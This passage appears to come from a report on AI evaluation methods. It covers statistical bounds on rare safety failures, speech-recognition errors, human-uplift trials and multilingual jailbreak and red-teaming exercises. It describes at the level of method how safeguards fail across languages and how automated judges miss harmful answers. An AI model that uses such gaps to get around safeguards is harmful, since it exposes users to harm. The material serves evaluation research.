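The same care applies when experts try to break a model's safeguards. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. To get a second independent trial, someone has to start from scratch.

### What a clean test allows

The usual formula for the standard error of a failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of trials. If a model has no failures in 20 trials, both p and the standard error are zero. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this wrongly suggests certainty.

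A better method asks how high the true rate could be before a clean test would be surprising. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

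If a system has no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. If only ten of those trials came from one group, the bound for that group is about 26%. (The 3/n approximation would give 30%, but it is less accurate for so few trials.) If the group's true failure rate were 20%, all ten trials would still succeed about one time in nine.

Drug-safety researchers already calculate such bounds for subgroups, for example by age or gender, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An evaluator who wants a bound of 0.3% for each of 20 groups needs 1,000 trials without a failure per group, or 20,000 in all. For all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the 3 in the formula must rise to about 6, which doubles the total to about 40,000.

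AdvBench, a widely used safety test, has 520 harmful requests. Kaur calculates that a model that gave no harmful answers on it could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57% on similar requests. At a million such requests a day, that would mean up to 5,700 harmful answers daily. The table gives the chance that a model with each true harm rate would pass with no failures, assuming independent trials.

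| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Kaur argues from such figures that safety benchmarks are useful for common harms but nearly useless for very rare ones. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

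A single failure can even be reassuring about the harm rate. At a rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one is better evidence for a rate of 0.5% than for 1%. That one failure still proves that the model can give a harmful answer.

The rule of three depends on several assumptions that a safety test can easily break, including that the trials are independent. Suppose 1,000 prompts are ten variations on each of 100 templates, and the model treats all variations of a template alike. There are then only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.3%. An evaluator needs some failures to see whether they cluster, so after a clean run the value of ρ has to come from another test or a cautious guess.

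The judge must also notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, says that before accepting a report of no harm, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a judge misses half of all harmful answers and finds none in 1,000, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.6%.

Because a model's output is partly random, one harmless answer to a prompt doesn't guarantee that the next will be harmless. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that produces an unsafe answer about once in a million attempts. An evaluator who collects ten answers to that prompt will almost certainly see no unsafe ones.

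Most importantly, the bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose 90% of real use resembles the test and the other 10% is completely different. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound for all use is

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.3%

because the test puts no limit on failures in the untested part. More prompts of the same kind can reduce only the first term, so the bound will never fall below 10%. People who search for weak spots make matters worse, since they can send most of their requests from the untested part.

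Kaur compared AdvBench and another safety benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real requests. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same result. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but their designers didn't intend them to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would settle the question.

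### How researchers choose test items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, including how their creators had chosen the test items.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% used only convenience sampling, which means taking items from data that were easy to get, and 27.0% used it for some of their items. (Elsewhere, the article gives 27.0% as the total share for convenience sampling, which doesn't fit this breakdown.) More than half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which the creators map out a task and choose items from different parts of it. This can cover small groups well, but the average score then depends on the creators' choices rather than on how often each kind of item occurs in use.

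Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenience sampling with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore poor evidence of how it would do with harder arithmetic, no matter how many past exams the benchmark includes.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers had to guess whether a difference between two models was larger than chance would produce.

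The review's findings on averages are more encouraging, since about 80% of the benchmarks reported scores for parts of the test, such as different topics or levels of difficulty. But these parts can be tiny. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, which had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. If a model solves both problems in a category, its failure rate on similar ones could still be as high as 78%, according to the exact formula.

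The review has its own limits. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately. Just 8.1% of the benchmarks covered alignment. The review also excluded tests that companies had released without formal peer review, which include many of the safety evaluations used to decide whether to release a model.

Kaur's preliminary look at nine public reports on frontier models suggests that their evaluations are no better documented. Only one result on harmful answers in the nine reports came with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None gave enough information to estimate how strongly the trials were related, so a reader couldn't calculate a reliable upper bound on the failure rate from any of them.

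## From correct outputs to outcomes for users

Testing a system on a large, representative sample can show how often its outputs are correct, but not what happens to the people who use it. One misheard word can send a taxi to the wrong street, and a patient can ignore good advice from a chatbot. A score that counts correct outputs therefore has limited construct validity as a measure of how well a system serves its users.

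### Street names in San Francisco

Taxi companies and emergency call centres have begun to use speech recognisers on their telephone lines. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such software can transcribe a street name. The researchers recruited 78 people living in the United States who spoke and read English. Each person made 29 recordings, saying "I'm on" followed by the name of a different San Francisco boulevard each time. The researchers ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. They accepted any spelling that sounded right, such as "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez".

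On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong. Accuracy was 64% for the 19 people whose only primary language was English and 46% for speakers whose primary language wasn't English. The second group appears to include only ten people, too few to measure the gap precisely. The other 49 speakers listed English alongside another primary language. The overall average implies an accuracy of about 55% for them, which is between the other two figures and so fits the same pattern.

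The researchers listened to the recordings and excluded two people whose audio was very poor. They judged that mispronunciation was unlikely to explain the errors. But they knew which name to expect, so their check doesn't show how often a human dispatcher would have misheard.

WER understates the problem. Whisper-Large had a WER of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong. If a recogniser hears "I'm on Font" as "I'm on Bont", its WER is 33%. In a longer request, such as "could you please send a taxi to pick me up on Font", the same mistake gives a WER of only 8%, though the taxi still goes to the wrong place.

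To measure the consequences, Zhou and colleagues looked up the transcripts from one model, Whisper-Base, on Google Maps. The place it returned was on average 1.26 miles by road from the right one for English primary speakers and 2.40 miles for the others. Whisper-Base is a small model that got only a little over half the names right, so a company with a better recogniser would probably send fewer cars to the wrong place.

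The averages leave out 212 transcripts for which Google Maps found no location. The researchers think this favours the recogniser, but a failed search may do less harm than a wrong result, because the system can ask the caller to repeat the name. Their estimate that San Francisco's taxi passengers would lose about 43,500 hours a year to errors is even rougher, because they assume that 2,000 passengers order by voice each weekday and that nobody confirms the address before the driver sets off.

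### Training on synthetic street names

Zhou and colleagues then tried to improve Whisper-Base with synthetic speech. They wanted each street name in many accents, but their voice-cloning program gave even a German speaker's cloned voice an American or British accent when it generated English. They avoided this by generating sentences in other languages with the street name in the middle, as in "Estoy en Washington", and extracting the recording of the name.

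Fewer than 1,000 of these clips, covering 16 languages, were enough to more than double Whisper-Base's accuracy for people whose primary language wasn't English. For people who had both English and another language as primary languages, accuracy rose to 1.6 times its original level. Vietnamese speakers also benefited, although the program can't speak Vietnamese.

These gains are for street names that were in the training clips. When the researchers trained the model on other street names, its overall accuracy on the 29 boulevards hardly changed. Accuracy did improve more for the speakers the model had originally transcribed worst than for the rest, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of some wider benefit. But speakers with unusually low scores tend to score higher when measured again, because part of a low score is bad luck. Because the average hardly changed, this effect could explain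 much of the pattern.

*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) describes a similar limit. After extra training on impaired speech, familiarity with the sentence helped more than familiarity with the speaker. A taxi company can work around this by downloading a list of every street in its city and training on all of them, but a hospital that needs to recognise any surname can't do the same as easily.

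### Choosing a recogniser by its word error rate

Like street names, values such as phone numbers, email addresses, file paths and doses need to be exactly right. For *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), 85 people read out workplace messages containing 1,482 such values. The paper tested 19 systems by checking whether each value could be recovered from the transcript. "212 555 0104" passes without its hyphens, but "500 micrograms" fails if the speaker said "500 milligrams". The table shows six of the systems.

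| System | WER | Values recovered | Recordings with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.8% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe | 5.9% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 6.9% | 91.6% | 67.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 8.2% | 90.9% | 68.7% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 10.3% | 75.2% | 33.7% |

The system with the lowest WER came twelfth at recovering values. A company that chose it for its WER would have to correct the transcripts of half its recordings, compared with under a third for the best systems. Even a system that recovers 91.8% of values makes errors in many recordings, because each recording contains about five values. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all five right would be about 0.918⁵, or 65%, which is close to the real result.

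Across all 19 systems, the rank correlation between WER and the share of values recovered was −0.28, where −1 would mean that the two measures ranked the systems identically. In the first version of the study, the correlation was −0.73. That version covered 12 systems and calculated WER by a stricter rule that could count a correct number as an error if the system wrote it in digits. The weak agreement therefore depends partly on how the researchers normalise transcripts and which systems they include. Besimple AI, which funded the work, wrote the messages to contain many difficult values, so ordinary dictation would need fewer repairs.

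Some errors make it harder to recover from others. *You don't understand me!* (2024) compares speech recognition for native speakers and learners of Swedish who practised conversation with a robot. The words for "understand" and "repeat" were among the common errors found only for learners. Learners use these words to say they haven't followed or to ask to hear something again, so the recogniser tended to make these errors when the conversation was already going wrong.

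Even a perfect transcript omits the speaker's tone. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on tasks where both the words and their delivery mattered. The systems often responded as if they had received only the text.

### Text that nobody said

Speech recognisers can also invent text. Koenecke, who led the 2020 audit, studied this with other researchers in "Careless Whisper" (2024). According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they ran more than 13,000 clips through OpenAI's Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

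About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful because they described violence, made false associations or implied false authority. In a set of 13,000 clips, that is roughly 130 transcripts with inventions, about 50 of them harmful. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do.

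WER counts these inventions as ordinary insertions, so an invented ten-word sentence in a 1,000-word transcript adds one percentage point, the same as ten stray "ands". But a fluent invented sentence is harder for a reader to spot than a garbled word, because nothing about it looks wrong. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions that occur during speech. That may be true of reviewers who check the transcript against the recording, but many people use a recogniser so that they don't have to listen to the recording.

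WER can't be calculated for a clip that contains no speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. Researchers instead count how often the recogniser prints any text. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper large-v3 printed text for 40.3% of clips without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on different clips. The rate depends on which sounds are used and how long they last, so neither figure shows how often Whisper invents text in, for example, a doctor's notes.

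Developers can reduce the problem. Aparin and colleagues cut their rate from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, with only a small increase in errors on real speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which presents a modified version of Whisper, reports no harmful inventions on the AphasiaBank recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though the modified model got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. If Koenecke and colleagues had identified only recordings on which Whisper failed, the result doesn't show whether the modified model invents text on others.

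### The work that speakers do

Benchmarks use fixed recordings, but people can try again when a voice system gets their words wrong. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson what they do when this happens. All identified as speakers of under-represented American dialects.

| Response to a failure | Share of participants |
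|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 83% |
| Speak louder* | 73% |
| Slow down* | 71% |
| Do the task by hand* | 69% |
| Pronounce words more carefully* | 67% |
| Stop using the technology | 50% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 27% |
| Ask another person to operate it | 22% |

*Not offered as an answer in Atlanta, where 58% said they changed how they spoke.

One participant from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it". Another, from Atlanta, said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". Many participants knew that developers had not designed the systems with them in mind but still blamed themselves when the systems failed.

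Liang and Wassink didn't survey speakers of Mainstream US English, who also repeat themselves to machines, so the answers don't show how much of this work is due to dialect. They recruited participants through community centres, universities, advertisements and word of mouth, so the results may not represent everyone in those communities. Everyone in the study reported using voice technology regularly, so many of the 50% who stop using the technology had probably given up on one device or task rather than on voice technology altogether.

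Still, these responses affect what a company can learn from its own records. Suppose half of a service's callers have a 10% error rate and the other half 50%, for an average of 30%. If everyone in the second half gives up, the recorded average falls to 10%, though the recogniser hasn't changed. Callers who stay and speak more carefully also reduce the measured error rate, but only through their own effort.

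A better test would measure how many attempts people need to complete a task, how long they take and how many people never finish. If each attempt at a street name were independent, a caller whose street names are recognised correctly 46% of the time would need 2.2 attempts on average, and a caller at 64% would need 1.6. The real difference may be larger, because a recogniser that gets a name wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

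### Medical advice from language models

Users of a language model influence the result even more, because they decide what to tell it, what to ask and which parts of the answer to act on. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured this effect in a randomised trial.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and listed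 the conditions they had considered.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people using the models.

The conversations show where the information was lost.

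| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred because people often gave the models incomplete information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with part of the relevant information, and participants supplied more in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

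The second loss came after the model replied, when participants left out about half of the correct suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

The gap of about 60 points overstates how much worse people using the models did than the models alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, which favours longer lists. If the models alone gave longer lists than the participants did, part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. The gap was also much smaller for the choice of what to do, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them in at most 44.2%. With Llama 3, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

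The participants were also acting out symptoms they had only read about. Someone with a real headache might describe it better or take the advice more seriously, but real fear could also make the conversation worse. We can't tell from the trial which effect is larger.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. For some scenarios, the models scored above 80% on the related questions, but fewer than 20% of participants answered correctly. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that acted as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice as often as people did. Their results also didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult, though with only ten scenarios per model,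 the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

All three models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will benefit. A model that asks better questions could recover much of the information that participants left out, but an exam that supplies all the facts in the question doesn't test that skill.

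### Novices in a biology laboratory

The same question matters for safety evaluations because a model that knows how to do something dangerous might not enable an untrained person to do it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew how much such a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

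Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an uplift trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet and mid-2025 frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that stood in for work that could be misused.

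Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models helped people finish, but the interval is wide enough that they could have more than doubled the chance of finishing.

Hong and colleagues' trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, which is small for an outcome this rare. Researchers would need about 320 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive.

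Other measures were more favourable to the models. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that participants with the models did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance, but it uses much more of the data than a comparison of four successes with five.

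Over the eight weeks, participants with AI models came to think the models helped less, while those without them increasingly thought the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People may have valued video more than written instructions because it shows how to perform a physical task.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biosecurity-related tasks done entirely on a computer. Those with language models did much better than those with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. The two trials are compatible, because answering questions and planning work on a screen don't require practical laboratory skills, but "uplift in biology" is too broad a description of either result.

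### Users who get more from a model

A benchmark score isn't an upper limit on what people can achieve with a model. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability m. Its user accepts a correct answer with probability a, and replaces a wrong answer with a correct one with probability r. Together they are right with probability

P = m·a + (1 − m)·r

The user improves on the model if the errors they fix outnumber the correct answers they reject, which means (1 − m)·r > m·(1 − a). Suppose a user accepts 95% of correct answers (a = 0.95) and fixes half of the wrong ones (r = 0.5). If the model is right 60% of the time (m = 0.6), the user's final answers are right 77% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, the user's final answers are right only about 93% of the time, so they would do better to accept everything.

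This may help explain why expertise in a subject isn't enough. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study, radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and the AI alone again did better.

Users gain most when they can recognise a correct answer after seeing it. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, a user who makes five attempts and can tell when one works will succeed 83% of the time. A programmer can test an answer by running the code, but a patient with a headache usually has no such test.

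People can also supply information that the benchmark leaves out. When Zhou and colleagues put all 29 street names into the prompt for the recognisers that accept one, average accuracy reached 76%, higher than Whisper-Large's 73% without the list. They meant this as a diagnostic rather than a realistic product, but a taxi service could make a similar shortlist from a caller's location.

### What a randomised trial supports

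Randomisation lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the AI model rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating the result. A claim should name the people and task, the AI access they received, the alternative they had, the length of the trial, and the size and uncertainty of the effect. It should also say that generalising beyond those conditions requires more evidence.

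The laboratory trial followed 153 novices for eight weeks. Those with access to mid-2025 models from three companies completed the core tasks at an estimated 0.79 times the rate of those with the internet alone (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Concluding that "AI doesn't help people do dangerous biology" would extend this result to people, models and tasks that the trial didn't include.

The template refers to access because the researchers assigned access. A participant who had a model but used it badly still counts in the AI group. This is the right comparison for predicting what happens when a company releases a model to similar people. It doesn't show what the same people could do after months of practice, and an average over novices is weak evidence about the most skilled user.

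People in the control group may use AI even though they aren't supposed to, which would make the groups more alike. Active Site blocked AI models on the computers it provided, but four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI tools to study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

The guidelines recommend a stricter standard of evidence for new claims about AI, with a p-value below 0.005 rather than the usual 0.05. The medical trial's finding that people named fewer relevant conditions with the models meets this standard, but the laboratory trial's strongest result for a single task doesn't. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, those with AI models did better on that task, with a p-value of 0.025. This comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer be as similar as randomisation made them.

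Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes trials more reliable. The guidelines also can't solve the problem that results arrive months after a trial ends. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. The medical trial collected its data between August and October 2024 and reached a journal 16 months later. Testing a new model then requires another trial with new participants, whereas a benchmark can be rerun within days.

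## Safety behaviour outside the languages and situations tested

Nobody can run a safety benchmark in every language, dialect and situation in which people use a model, so safety benchmarks have gaps, just as speech benchmarks omit some accents. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply in Korean, and a model that behaves well in conversation may misbehave when it works alone with access to a company's email.

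### The same requests in ten languages

In February 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes tested whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 worked equally well in ten languages. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

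The full set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 tried to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its rules), 148 were about private information, and 100 each were about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though for some languages they translated only part of the set. People who knew the relevant language then judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning relevant and unlikely to enable harm.

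On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though the researchers don't disclose which model is which. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all the results were within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. Mandarin and Japanese were among the languages with lower scores, and both have plenty of text to train on, so a shortage of it can't be the whole reason. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best of the other languages for one model and 14% below for the other.

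Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to these prompts only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category, so one model's results are weak evidence of how well another's safeguards work in that language.

The Cantonese results were more reassuring, as the models gave unacceptable answers about as often as in English. But the Cantonese test had only 148 prompts and none on jailbreaking. If about 85% of responses were acceptable in both languages, and the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about eight percentage points either side of zero. The translation software also kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin. The annotators judged responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants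 in Canada, so some requests that were meant to be malicious no longer counted as malicious under Canadian law.

In Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models more often produced nonsense. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's parent, one replied with an incoherent passage about an American village and a career in film. The annotators introduced a "not applicable" label partly for such cases. A nonsensical answer may do no harm, but it doesn't show that a safeguard works. If a model fails to help a criminal only because its Telugu is poor, a later model with better Telugu could be more dangerous.

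### Graders that work better in some languages

A third language model also graded the responses. Evaluators often use a model this way because human grading is slow and expensive, but its verdicts matched the human ones better in some languages than in others.

| Language | Responses on which the judge and the human annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
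| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less each |

The automated judge's acceptability score can differ from the annotators' score by at most the rate at which they disagree on individual responses. If b is the share of responses that only the judge accepts, and c the share that only the annotators accept, the disagreement rate is b + c and the difference between the scores is b − c. In Japanese, the scores could therefore differ by up to 18.9 points, which is more than the largest difference the exercise found between English and any other language.

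The errors also tended to make the models look safer. In the most common kind of disagreement, a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Suppose that 20% of answers are harmful in both English and Japanese, and that the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English but only half in Japanese. With no false alarms, the measured harm rates would be 18% in English and 10% in Japanese, so the model would appear safer in Japanese only because the judge missed more harmful answers.

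Human annotators also make mistakes. Most languages had few annotators, and some gave different ratings when they saw the same prompt again. Each language also had its own team, so a strict team would lower its language's score and disagree more often with a lenient judge. This could account for part of the Japanese result. The annotators attributed over 80% of the differences between English and other languages to the content of the responses rather than their own subjectivity, but they were assessing their own consistency.

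The network used two judge models as well as human annotators in its next exercise, in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes that exercise, which tested AI agents in English and eight other languages on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), a study of the network, found no later exercise. The public results therefore describe models that developers have long since surpassed, so the methods are more useful today than the scores.

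### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

In a red-teaming exercise, people try to provoke failures instead of working through a fixed list of prompts. In late 2024, IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, had participants from nine Asian countries look for stereotypes in four models' output, in English and regional languages. It published the results in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

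Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that participants found nearly 70% of the incidents in regional languages and that 86.1% of all incidents took only a single prompt. Both figures are shares of the incidents found, so they don't measure how often a prompt produces bias. If participants wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, bias was about equally common in those languages and the others. If they wrote half, it was about 2.3 times as common in the regional languages.

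What counts as a harmful stereotype also varies by country. In IMDA's red teaming challenge, participants helped identify the three main concerns about bias in each country before testing began. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting local people about where to set the threshold for harm. Local input makes each country's result more meaningful to the people who live there, but harder to compare with other countries' results.

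The challenge's 2026 successor had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. It tested whether AI applications leak data, so it can't show whether bias in regional languages has declined.

### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Dialect can affect a model's behaviour even when the model understands the text. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise, a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their translations into standard English. For example, "they be feelin too real", from a tweet about bad dreams, was translated as "they feel too real".

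They put each text t into a prompt such as "a person who says t tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The association between an adjective x and AAE is then

association(x) = average of log [ P(x | AAE text) / P(x | standard English text) ]

A positive value means the model links the adjective more with the AAE speaker. The prompt never mentions race. A second set, whose tweets weren't matched for meaning, gave broadly the same results.

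When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, it associated them only with positive adjectives, but it associated text in African American English (AAE) only with negative ones. The researchers also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for AAE and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. The text's dialect changed the models' decisions, although no court decides cases this way and the averages include models that were already old in 2024.

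Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to study the effect of training with human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the model. Only GPT-3.5 had this training. The table shows, on a scale from −2 to 2, how favourable the adjectives were that each model most strongly associated with African Americans or AAE.

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
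| Text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. A developer who asked only direct questions would have concluded that the training had worked. The comparison involves only two models, which may differ in other ways, so it is better evidence that the two tests can give different results than it is evidence of what human feedback does in general.

### Dialect tests on later models

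*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same tweets to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, and the paper measured the gap by Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated standard English as more articulate, with a d of about 0.6 to 0.7. The gap for determination was negligible, at below 0.2.

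The gaps were generally larger when the models were given both versions together. DeepSeek's average d rose by 52%, but other versions of Llama didn't show the increase consistently. Using a model to rank job applicants involves this kind of comparison, so tests that present one text at a time may understate the problem.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse in side-by-side comparisons. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they asked models what African Americans are like, whereas Kondapally and colleagues asked them to rate a tweet and told them its dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found the largest gaps on articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and some of that could be a judgement about informal writing rather than about the writer. Hofmann and colleagues had checked for this by testing other dialects, including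 Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and found that neither explained their results.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English, and positive ones about 11% less likely. These effects are small, only modestly larger than those of swapping a trivial detail, such as whether a person likes red or blue.

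The researchers conclude that the models also penalise Nigerian Pidgin, but the evidence is weaker. Negative adjectives were about 13% more likely after Pidgin, but positive ones were also 7% to 10% more likely, depending on the setting. The models raised the probability of both "loud" and "quiet" for the same speakers. This looks more like uncertainty about unfamiliar text than a stereotype. In addition, a language model wrote the Pidgin sentences, though native speakers checked them.

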